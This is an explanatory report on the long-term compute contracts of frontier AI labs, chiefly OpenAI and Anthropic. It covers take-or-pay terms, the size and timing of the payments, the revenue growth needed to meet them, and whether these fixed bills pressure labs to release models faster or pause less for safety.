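# Long-term compute purchase commitments and the conduct of frontier AI labs

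## How a compute commitment works

A compute commitment is a binding contract to buy or lease computing capacity over several years. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, sign these contracts to secure compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power they use to train models and run them for users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each committed hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of Anthropic's payments fall due nearly two decades from now, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The labs owe much of this money whether or not they use the capacity. Can a lab that owes fixed sums for years afford to stop when it thinks it should?

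In November 2026, Anthropic amended its Form S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the same filing, it warned investors that its models may soon speed up AI research enough to meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. People who follow the labs disagree about whether spending of this size would sway a safety decision, and much of their disagreement depends on contract terms and simple accounting.

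### Why labs buy years ahead

Labs need compute to serve customers and to do research, meaning the experiments and training runs behind the next model. Anthropic spends more on research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

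A lab could rent all of this on demand. *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*, a guide for buyers from the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists that option alongside reserved machines, discounts for committed spending, and prepaid blocks of capacity. It warns that specialised processors are now so scarce that a customer can't be sure any will be free when it needs them. Renting late also costs more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. It told investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts and, as Rijo noted, named the purchase as one of two main causes of that quarter's operating loss.

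New capacity takes years to build. *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a March 2026 survey of legal risks by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, cites waits of eight to 24 months for equipment and up to five years for a grid connection. Labs also reserve chips early. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's contract with Google comes with a further block of Google's own AI chips for 2028 to 2031. So a lab that wants to train a large model in 2029 has to commit well before it knows whether customers will pay for the model or how dangerous it will look.

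### Why suppliers want long terms

Suppliers borrow heavily to build, and their lenders want to know who will pay the rent. According to Quinn Emanuel, a developer usually takes a loan of two to five years to cover construction and the first years of operation, then replaces it with longer-term debt. To get the longer-term debt, it has to show income from a tenant. The original lenders often have no income to assess, so many lend against contracts that a tenant has signed but not yet started paying on.

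Lenders rely on the tenant because the physical collateral is poor. Few others want an AI data centre, because its special cooling, wiring and layout make it expensive to convert to other uses. The chips also lose value quickly. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, spreads their cost over six years, but lawyers and engineers who work on such projects tend to estimate a useful life of three to four, and some analysts put it at two to three. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 have dropped by roughly 70–90% since 2023, when it was a standard AI chip. Rating agencies reportedly also rely on the tenant, and in effect cap a project's credit rating at the tenant's own.

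A loan can be explicitly tied to one customer. One of CoreWeave's financing documents gives a code name to a single customer's order form and sets a minimum level of liquid funds that varies between $50 million and $100 million over the life of the deal. CoreWeave also has an assurance from Nvidia, which must buy whatever capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032 under an agreement worth $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

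A supplier with this much debt could put its own loans at risk by excusing a large customer from its payments. Most data-centre loan agreements contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan can count as a default on the borrower's others.

### One contract from signature to payment

Labs and suppliers keep most of these contracts private. One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025 and which is public in redacted form. It is a framework agreement, and the amounts, prices and dates are in separate order forms that the companies treat as confidential. The order forms override the framework wherever the two conflict. CoreWeave also redacted several figures in the framework itself.

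OpenAI first reserves a specified amount and type of CoreWeave's computing capacity for its exclusive use in an order form. It may use the machines to serve its own customers, but it may not rent out or resell the capacity to another company unless CoreWeave agrees.

After signing, the supplier delivers a large order in stages. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX a reduced fee for capacity at two data-centre clusters while the machines came online in May and June 2026, and $1.25 billion a month after that, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's contract with Microsoft dates from November 2025, but the spending period began only a year later, and Anthropic may cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. In general, a supplier collects its money as it hands over working capacity and receives little at signing.

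Late delivery usually postpones payments without reducing them. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre for CoreWeave. The customer accepted a new delivery schedule and a later expiry date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. A delay can still hurt the lab. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running, and expects any gap between them to reduce Anthropic's growth and profit margin.

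Under a take-or-pay term, once the capacity is running, the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses what it reserved. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue on such terms. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon have the same effect through what Sean calls a true-up, in which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The minimum with Google is $121.3 billion for the period from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services in that time, it would owe a further $21.3 billion.

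The OpenAI agreement with CoreWeave also shuts some of the side exits. OpenAI may not hold back a payment or set it off against money that CoreWeave owes it. The agreement has a cap on each company's liability, but the cap does not limit the fees. In the other direction, OpenAI generally owes nothing for service that CoreWeave suspends or cannot perform because of an outside event. Roughly speaking, the supplier carries the risk that the machines are late or out of action, and the lab carries the risk that it no longer wants them. (Not every supplier accepts even that much. Morgan Lewis tells buyers to check whether the provider has promised more than "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply the capacity.)

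Either OpenAI or CoreWeave may end their agreement if the other commits a material breach and fails to fix it, or enters insolvency proceedings. OpenAI may also cancel an order form after an outside event has interrupted service for 30 days, which is relevant to whether a government-ordered pause would excuse payment. CoreWeave redacted part of the termination section, but the readable part does not let OpenAI leave because it has decided to use less compute. Anthropic's contract with Amazon is about as strict, since Anthropic can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon does not fix. Either lab can try to renegotiate, but its supplier has to agree to any change.

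A lab that runs short of money goes through several steps before the contract ends. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any point in the next four months. If OpenAI pays late, it owes a finance charge and CoreWeave may cut off service. If the debt remains unpaid after a grace period, CoreWeave may terminate the contract. OpenAI then owes a termination sum, whose formula CoreWeave redacted. CoreWeave must use its best efforts to sell or transfer the servers, and it deducts the proceeds from what OpenAI owes. The final cost of a default would therefore depend heavily on demand for the servers at the time.

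### What counts as a commitment

News reports use the word "deal" for arrangements that bind a lab to very different degrees. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are purchase commitments with firm minimums. Its contract with SpaceX, as SpaceX disclosed it in May 2026, was much looser because either side could end it on 90 days' notice. Payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 would total roughly $45 billion, but if Anthropic gave notice, it would owe only about three more months, or $3.75 billion.

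Under a lease, the lab rents a building or equipment for a set term. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists a 20-year lease under which TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, will provide Anthropic with about 401 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Kentucky from late 2027. Tenants who lease space often install their own servers, so they need another contract for the chips.

Labs also lease chips, sometimes through a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the lab. Only the lease appears on the lab's balance sheet, not the loan. One such entity bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to capefearadvisors, it has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion.

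Broadcom also leases equipment to one of Anthropic's subsidiaries. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are in effect IOUs, instead of cash. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the principal every quarter. The subsidiary can therefore pay less in the early years, but it owes more later. At that rate, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years grows to about $1.56 billion.

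A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree, and normally obliges neither of them to buy anything. An announced target binds a lab even less. The $500 billion figure for Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is a target, whereas OpenAI is bound by its purchase agreement with Oracle, which Quinn Emanuel put at $300 billion in March 2026. An announced contract value may also be a maximum. The total of about $22.4 billion that CoreWeave (2025) announced for its contracts with OpenAI is a ceiling, because it adds together three figures that CoreWeave had each described as "up to" an amount.

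A headline total can combine several kinds of commitment. In October 2026 Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases by Anthropic, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The $895.4 billion in the November filing also combines purchases and leases, and it includes contracts that Anthropic signed after the quarter ended. But Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the additional Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which the company expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding a lab's total to its suppliers' totals would count the same contracts twice, because suppliers report them as remaining performance obligations, which are sales under contract that they have not yet delivered. For example, the backlog of roughly $578 billion that Amazon reported for its cloud business as of 30 September 2026 already includes the $110 billion that Anthropic owes it.

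### Fixed costs and falling revenue

When fixed payments make up a larger share of a company's costs, a given fall in revenue causes a larger fall in profit. Accountants call this operating leverage.

A hypothetical company has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, for a profit of 20. In the first case, 60 of the costs vary with sales and 20 are fixed. In the second, 20 vary and 60 are fixed. Revenue then drops by 30% in both cases.

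| After the fall | Mostly variable costs | Mostly fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 70 | 70 |
| Variable costs | 42 | 14 |
| Fixed costs | 20 | 60 |
| Profit | 8 | −4 |

With mostly variable costs, the company still makes money, and its revenue could fall by half before profit reached zero, compared with only a quarter if its costs were mostly fixed. But fixed costs also make profit rise faster when revenue grows. If revenue had risen by 30%, profit would have reached 32 with mostly variable costs and 44 with mostly fixed ones. So a lab that expects to grow fast has an ordinary commercial reason to take on fixed bills, though doing so makes it depend on that growth.

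Long compute contracts give a lab more fixed costs, while its income can still fall quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reported, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has been trying to pass some of this commitment on to customers by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum purchases. Cash reserves also help, because a lab with more cash can sustain losses for longer.

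### Three kinds of stop

A lab that decides to "stop" might be doing any of several things, with quite different effects on its accounts.

The mildest is a release hold, in which the lab keeps a finished model from customers while still selling older ones. Its existing revenue continues, but it gives up whatever the new model would have earned and may lose customers if a rival has something better.

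A research pause is a halt or sharp cut in capabilities research, the experiments and training runs meant to make models more capable. Existing models stay on sale, so revenue continues, at least for a while. Research takes most of Anthropic's compute spending, and a lab with similar spending that rented its research machines by the hour would save a lot of money by pausing. But a lab with take-or-pay contracts must keep paying for the machines, so it saves little unless it can find other work for them.

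A service shutdown, the withdrawal of models that customers already use, directly reduces revenue. If the company in the example withdrew products that brought in half its sales, it would break even with mostly variable costs but lose 20 with mostly fixed costs.

The financial effect of a pause also depends on whether a lab stops alone. If it does, its rivals keep selling, and customers who pay by use can switch to them almost at once. If the leading labs all stop together, whether by agreement or under a law, customers have nowhere better to go, and each lab probably keeps more of its revenue. A lab owes its suppliers the same minimum payments either way, but a joint stop would reduce what it could recover on the capacity it had stopped using. A single lab that paused during a chip shortage could hope that its supplier would agree to place the capacity with someone else, and even if the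 lab defaulted, reselling the servers would reduce its debt. If every large buyer paused research in the same month, suppliers would have a great many machines to place at once, probably at low prices.

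## What OpenAI and Anthropic owe, and the revenue they need

OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the compute that AI firms have contracted to buy. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) draws on a ledger of signed contracts in which OpenAI owes $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion. These totals use the contracts' face values, some of which are upper limits. The pressure on a lab depends more on when payments are due and how fast its sales are growing than on the total it owes. Anthropic disclosed most of the relevant numbers in its Form S-1. OpenAI has not filed one, so outsiders have to rely on its suppliers' filings, company announcements and leaked presentations.

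### OpenAI's contracts

| Supplier | Amount | Years | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Five years | Signed; exit terms undisclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | – | Signed; exit terms undisclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | – | Signed; exit terms undisclosed |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Set in confidential order forms | OpenAI can cancel part |
| Cerebras, a chip company | About $20 billion | – | OpenAI can cancel part |
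| TensorWave, which rents out AMD chips | 457 megawatts | Six years | – |

A dash means that the sources used here do not give that term. Two of the amounts come from subtraction. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at $248 billion, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion minimum leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. The other amount comes from AIStockWire's joint figure of $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras. With these two amounts included, the first five rows add up to exactly the ledger's total for OpenAI.

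No public document shows whether OpenAI could cancel the contracts behind $688 billion of the $730.4 billion. Those contracts might be as strict as Anthropic's or much looser, so calling the whole sum either an unavoidable debt or a set of options would be a guess.

The Oracle contract runs for five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). It therefore averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI currently earns from all its customers. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. Some investors had raised OpenAI's number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts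 sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue and OpenAI doesn't.

AIStockWire treats the whole Oracle contract as part of Stargate, so adding Stargate's $500 billion target to the table would count the same sites twice. Oracle still has to build much of the capacity. It announced on 20 November that it had secured all the funding it needs to build it, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

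OpenAI has continued to sign compute contracts, including a deal with TensorWave that was reported in mid-November (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), too late for AIStockWire's count. The deal is probably large, because Anthropic's contracts with two other chip-rental companies, Nscale and Lambda, cover about the same amount of power for the same six years and total roughly $80 billion.

### How OpenAI expects to pay

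In July 2026 OpenAI prepared a presentation for a computing deal, and the *Financial Times* later obtained the figures. OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, well above the roughly $600 billion it had given investors in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). This is a plan, and OpenAI could cut any part not under contract. The plan overlaps heavily with the contracts in the table, so adding the two totals would count much of the spending twice.

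OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, an almost tenfold rise that averages 77% a year. Its annualized revenue in September was nearly $50 billion, which would still have to grow about sevenfold to reach the 2030 projection.

Even on that path, compute would cost more than OpenAI's total revenue. *OpenAI预计未来五年将烧掉近2800亿美元现金 收入将增长10倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the presentation projected $840 billion in revenue through 2030, $16 billion less than the compute bill. Salaries, marketing and all other costs come on top. OpenAI therefore expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over the five years (negative free cash flow), before any money from investors or lenders.

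These numbers also allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's other costs. If OpenAI paid the entire $856 billion compute bill in cash as it went, a shortfall of $278 billion would imply other costs of about $262 billion. But Stan points out that partners finance much of the construction, so some of the $856 billion won't leave OpenAI's accounts by 2030, and its other costs are probably higher than $262 billion.

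Investors and lenders have to cover the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered the valuation it seeks in private fundraising to $1.25 trillion. The projected shortfall is more than a fifth of that. OpenAI can meet its plan only if investors and lenders keep believing in its growth for several more years. A lab in that position has to worry about how a delay would look to investors, as well as the sales it would lose.

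### Anthropic's contracts

| Supplier | Amount | Years | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum owed regardless of use; exit only over Google's breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum owed regardless of use; exit only over Amazon's breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel undelivered blocks |
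| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | A ceiling; the original May contract allowed exit on 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | About $80 billion | Six years | Signed cloud contracts |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion before interest | Five-year leases | Signed leases |
| Google, further chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Outside Anthropic's table of obligations |

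The first three rows total $276.2 billion. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its contract and gets about $34 billion a year for the three together. Anthropic Direct is the company's programme for setting up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment from them. The figure for Nscale and Lambda comes from *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026).

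In the amendment it filed on 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, EconoTimes reported. The first six rows of the table add up to about $602 billion. Smaller deals and long property leases, such as TeraWulf's, presumably make up most of the difference.

About half of the $900.9 billion, $451.2 billion, is estimated payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by 30 September. AIStockWire notes that some of these leases can be terminated and that others depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining finance or permits. It marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's other contracts as non-cancellable, a label it gives to no other buyer's contracts. AIStockWire lists data-centre leases in a separate table, which is the main reason its total for Anthropic is so much lower than the company's own. Anthropic probably has firm obligations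 of more than $400 billion, and will owe a good part of the rest if the landlords provide the data centres.

### Why the October totals disagree

News reports in October 2026 variously said that Anthropic owed $475 billion, $567 billion, $750 billion or $800 billion. All four figures came from the Form S-1 that Anthropic first published on 26 October. The filing left the overall total blank, as Rijo noted, so each reader added up the parts that seemed relevant.

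Forlini started from $417 billion of deals with various providers and added Google's further chips, for a total of $542–567 billion. The $475 billion of cloud purchases that Kahn counted includes at least $389.9 billion owed to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. This "at least" figure equals the sum of the October minimums for the first three ($114.5 billion, $110.0 billion and $44.9 billion) and the maximum for SpaceX ($120.5 billion). Kahn's higher total of $750 billion matches the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion of Anthropic Direct leases and the top estimate for Google's further chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated roughly $800 billion from the same filing.

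An earlier count of $517 billion, which Parekh took from the news site The Information, was calculated in yet another way. Reporters had added up deals that Anthropic had announced or that the press had reported, many at their maximum ("up to") values.

On 2 November, Anthropic gave the figure it had previously left blank, $895.4 billion, and eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion. Some of the increase since the summer reflects a real rise in commitments. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June.

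### The revenue Anthropic needs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Multiplied by four, that is about $68 billion a year. The November filing divides the payments into three periods:

| Period | Payments | Average per year | Compared with $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | 1.04 times |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | 1.7 times |
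| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | 0.4 times |

The second row is the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, minus the first year's $70.7 billion, spread over three and a quarter years. The third row is the rest of the $900.9 billion, spread over fifteen years.

Suppliers hand over capacity in stages, so Anthropic's payments in the second period almost certainly start below the average of $117 billion a year and end above it. If they climbed at a steady pace from the first year's level, Anthropic would owe about $142 billion in 2030 alone. The Google and Microsoft minimums run until 2033 and Amazon's until 2036, so most of the last $449.3 billion probably falls due early in that period, and payments would not drop straight to the average of $30 billion a year. Payments in the later years also look small because Anthropic hasn't yet signed the contracts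 for them. A company still training large models in 2035 will be paying for many chips that today's contracts don't cover.

Google's further chips for 2028 to 2031 also seem to come on top. Spread evenly, they would add $31–38 billion a year.

Anthropic needs revenue well above its compute payments to cover its other costs. In the third quarter it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $567 million, so its other costs were about $7.7 billion. Of that, $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The remaining $5.7 billion, which covers salaries, sales and other expenses, would come to almost $23 billion over a full year.

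A better test uses the ratio of revenue to compute expense. According to Sacra, a research firm, Anthropic's ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, when it made an operating profit of $974 million, and 1.72 in the third, when it made a small loss. The table below applies those ratios to average payments of $117 billion a year. The growth rates run from the third quarter of 2026 to the spring of 2029, the middle of the 2027–2030 period.

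| What revenue has to cover | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of today's | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute payments alone | $117 billion | 1.7 | 22% |
| All costs, at the third-quarter ratio | $202 billion | 3.0 | 49% |
| All costs, at the second-quarter ratio | $244 billion | 3.6 | 59% |

This is only a rough guide, because payments in a given year differ from the expense recorded for that year, and Anthropic also buys compute under short contracts that barely appear in a long-term schedule. A lab could also manage with a lower ratio if it spent less on staff per dollar of sales. Still, Anthropic seems to need about $200 billion in annual revenue by 2029.

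By recent standards that isn't much growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier and 3.6 times what it had been six months earlier. Even in the hardest row of the table, the company has nearly three years to grow 3.6-fold again.

Revenue growth has slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. If the growth rate kept shrinking by the same proportion every quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, which would not cover the compute payments. Two data points are far too few for a forecast, and Mowshowitz believes growth is likely picking up again in the fourth quarter. Still, the ability to cover those payments depends heavily on whether the mid-2026 slowdown was temporary. In its filing, Anthropic told investors to expect its growth rate to decline over time.

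Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company tries to allow for this by planning around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic expects to beat such a scenario about nine times in ten. The rule is sensible, but how well it protects the company depends on how accurately the company estimates the odds. Anthropic has signed a large share of its contracts since then, after months of extraordinary sales that would have led almost any forecaster to raise the low end of the range.

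### Cash on hand and the November share sale

Anthropic can use its reserves and credit, as well as sales, to make its payments. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year.

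Anthropic then sold shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a figure of $81.3 billion, which leaves out extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. On the same day, Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of these companies supply its compute, so some of that money will go back to them as payment for chips and cloud services.

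Adding the $117.6 billion of new money to Anthropic's September balance gives about $250 billion, before subtracting fees and the company's spending since then. That is 3.5 times what Anthropic owes in the first year.

If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs at $23 billion, Anthropic would fall short by about $26 billion in the first year and by $72 billion a year after that, or roughly $260 billion in total by the end of 2030. Its cash and credit lines would just about cover this. If the cost of Google's further chips were added, the money would run out around the end of 2029. So Anthropic could survive the next two years without the growth in the table, but it needs that growth to avoid using up its reserves and to persuade investors that it won't.

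Some of its funding depends more directly on growth. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Forlini, Broadcom could also provide $42 billion of infrastructure financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. A lab with disappointing sales could therefore have less outside money available just when it needs more.

### Customers can leave faster than Anthropic can

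At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. The rest of its future revenue depends on customers who are free to leave. The contracted sales are less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes suppliers in a single year, and just over 1% of the $900.9 billion.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. Its customer base is also fairly broad. Over 12 months, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, and about 250 of those spent more than $10 million each, so Anthropic could probably survive losing any one of them.

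A price war or a better model from a rival could hurt revenue from all customers at once. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut prices. Mowshowitz attributes its weaker third quarter partly to customers who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's new one. Revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, so this is weak evidence that a disappointing model can affect a lab's revenue within months. The lab would have arranged its compute years earlier, on the assumption that its models would keep up.

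OpenAI's exposure is harder to judge because it publishes no comparable breakdown of its customers. But it has the same basic mismatch, and it owes Oracle alone an average of $60 billion a year.

### Google and Meta can pay from other businesses

Google and Meta also build frontier models and spend heavily on compute, but both earn most of their money from advertising. If customers stopped paying for Google's AI models, Google could still pay for its data centres with what it earns from search and YouTube. AIStockWire's ledger lists $65.2 billion of outside compute contracts for Meta, less than a tenth of OpenAI's total. Neither company needs its AI revenue to grow several times over by 2029 to stay solvent.

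They may still have reasons to hurry. Google's advertising, for example, depends on people using its search engine, and a rival's chatbot could draw them away. Google is also due at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic and owns shares in the company. If Anthropic's sales faltered, Google could lose both a customer and an investment, though it would still have its own business to fall back on.

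## The case that the payments push labs to sell faster and pause less

OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or social network to help pay their compute bills, so critics expect the bills to affect the two labs' conduct. They argue that fixed payments make a lab sell faster, for example by adding advertising, widening its range of products or releasing models sooner. They also argue that the payments make a lab less willing to hold back a model or pause research for safety reasons. The first claim could be true without the second, since a lab might put advertisements in its chatbot to help pay for data centres and still refuse to release a model that it thought dangerous.

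### Who makes the argument

The claim that the payments push labs to sell faster comes mostly from analysts and politicians. In October 2025, when OpenAI had signed about $1 trillion of deals, Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson said the company was "in no position to make any of these commitments", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. In March 2026, Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum Group, said the market didn't necessarily appreciate OpenAI's "reckless approach to growth and spending", Newsfilter reported. He also said investors want revenue to rise fast enough to justify the spending, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*. InterCapital, an investors' site, described Anthropic's finances as a race between sales growth and "a contractually fixed compute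 bill".

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 28 January 2026, US Senator Elizabeth Warren compared about $1.4 trillion of planned spending over eight years, or $175 billion a year, with annualised revenue of $20 billion (Warren, 2026). She estimated that OpenAI could fall up to $300 billion short even if it met its own sales projections. The estimate is rough because it leaves out revenue before 2028, but also assumes that OpenAI would spend all its later revenue on compute. OpenAI has since scaled back the plans behind the $1.4 trillion. Warren's concern was a taxpayer bailout, so her letter supports only the commercial claim.

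Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, came closer to the claim that the payments make labs pause less. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), or "skip steps in the oversight process". But he meant pressure from rivals. According to PBS News (2026), Coxon believes both labs care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

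*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, argues that a pause "could become a contract problem" between Anthropic and its largest financial partners, which are also among its largest investors.

### How the pressure would work

The commitments put pressure on labs because payments fall due on set dates. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, whether its next model succeeds, fails or is still in testing. It can cover this by selling more, finding new investors or lenders, or persuading suppliers to accept less or wait longer. Holding back its best model could make all three harder.

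The sales lost to a pause grow over time. By the estimate based on its third-quarter costs, Anthropic's revenue has to grow by 49% a year to reach $202 billion by the spring of 2029. If the company held back a new model for six months, and sales stayed flat for those months before growing at 49% again, it would lose only about $3.6 billion of sales during the hold. But by spring 2029 its revenue would be running at $166 billion a year, $36 billion below what it needed, and it would still owe its suppliers as much as before. To catch up by then, it would have to grow by 62% a year after the hold.

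These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast. The cost would be lower if customers kept buying more of the older models during the hold, and higher if a rival released something better.

A delay could also make it harder to raise money, because investors are paying for expected growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the data firm PitchBook could justify Anthropic's valuation only if revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. The essay therefore calls a pause "a hole in the thesis" on which people buy the shares. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, reported that its clients worried that a government might regulate or stop AI development after a large cyberattack. A voluntary pause is different, but a lab might well increase that worry if it announced that it had built something too dangerous to release.

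OpenAI is more exposed on this point than Anthropic, because it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in by 2030. Warren's letter quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's strategy "requires near-constant fundraising".

The lab's remaining option is to ask its suppliers for relief. Many of them have borrowed against the lab's payments and can't easily waive them, and the lab would be asking just when its newest product was earning nothing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* treats the overlap between Anthropic's suppliers and its investors as a further obstacle to pausing, but the overlap could just as well make pausing easier, because a supplier that owns a large stake in Anthropic would hurt itself by forcing the company into default.

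The payments can influence a lab even if it never misses one. Its finance staff can work out the cost of a six-month hold long before anyone proposes one, so executives would already know that cost when they decided whether a model was safe to release.

But a lab can also pay its bills from cash it has already raised. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, Parekh reported, and after its share sale it has about $250 billion. It could easily absorb the $3.6 billion from a six-month hold. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says that an interruption would hit "a balance sheet with no slack", but that was doubtful even in June. The pressure on Anthropic today therefore comes mainly from investors' expectations and from the larger payments due after 2027. The mechanism fits OpenAI better, because its plan depends on money it has yet to raise.

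### Evidence that the bills speed up selling

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in some versions of ChatGPT. Warren presented the advertisements as a small part of the company's answer to the funding gap. She cited an analysts' estimate that advertising could bring in $25 billion a year by 2030, a seventh of the $175 billion a year she had calculated.

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned in February over the advertisements. She accepts that models are expensive to run and that advertising brings in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). But she objects that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationship problems, which an advertiser could exploit, and she doesn't trust OpenAI to keep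 its promises about this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Even a critic of the advertisements therefore recognises the cost of compute as a reason for them, but this doesn't show that long contracts were the cause, since a lab that rented every machine by the hour would still have to pay to serve its free users.

Anthropic's multi-year customer contracts, which set minimum purchases, are better evidence. Kahn links them to the mismatch between Anthropic's fixed bills and its customers' freedom to leave. Customers who sign them owe Anthropic a minimum, much as Anthropic owes its suppliers, so the company is in effect passing on part of its own obligation. It would have less reason to do this if it could cut its compute bill at will.

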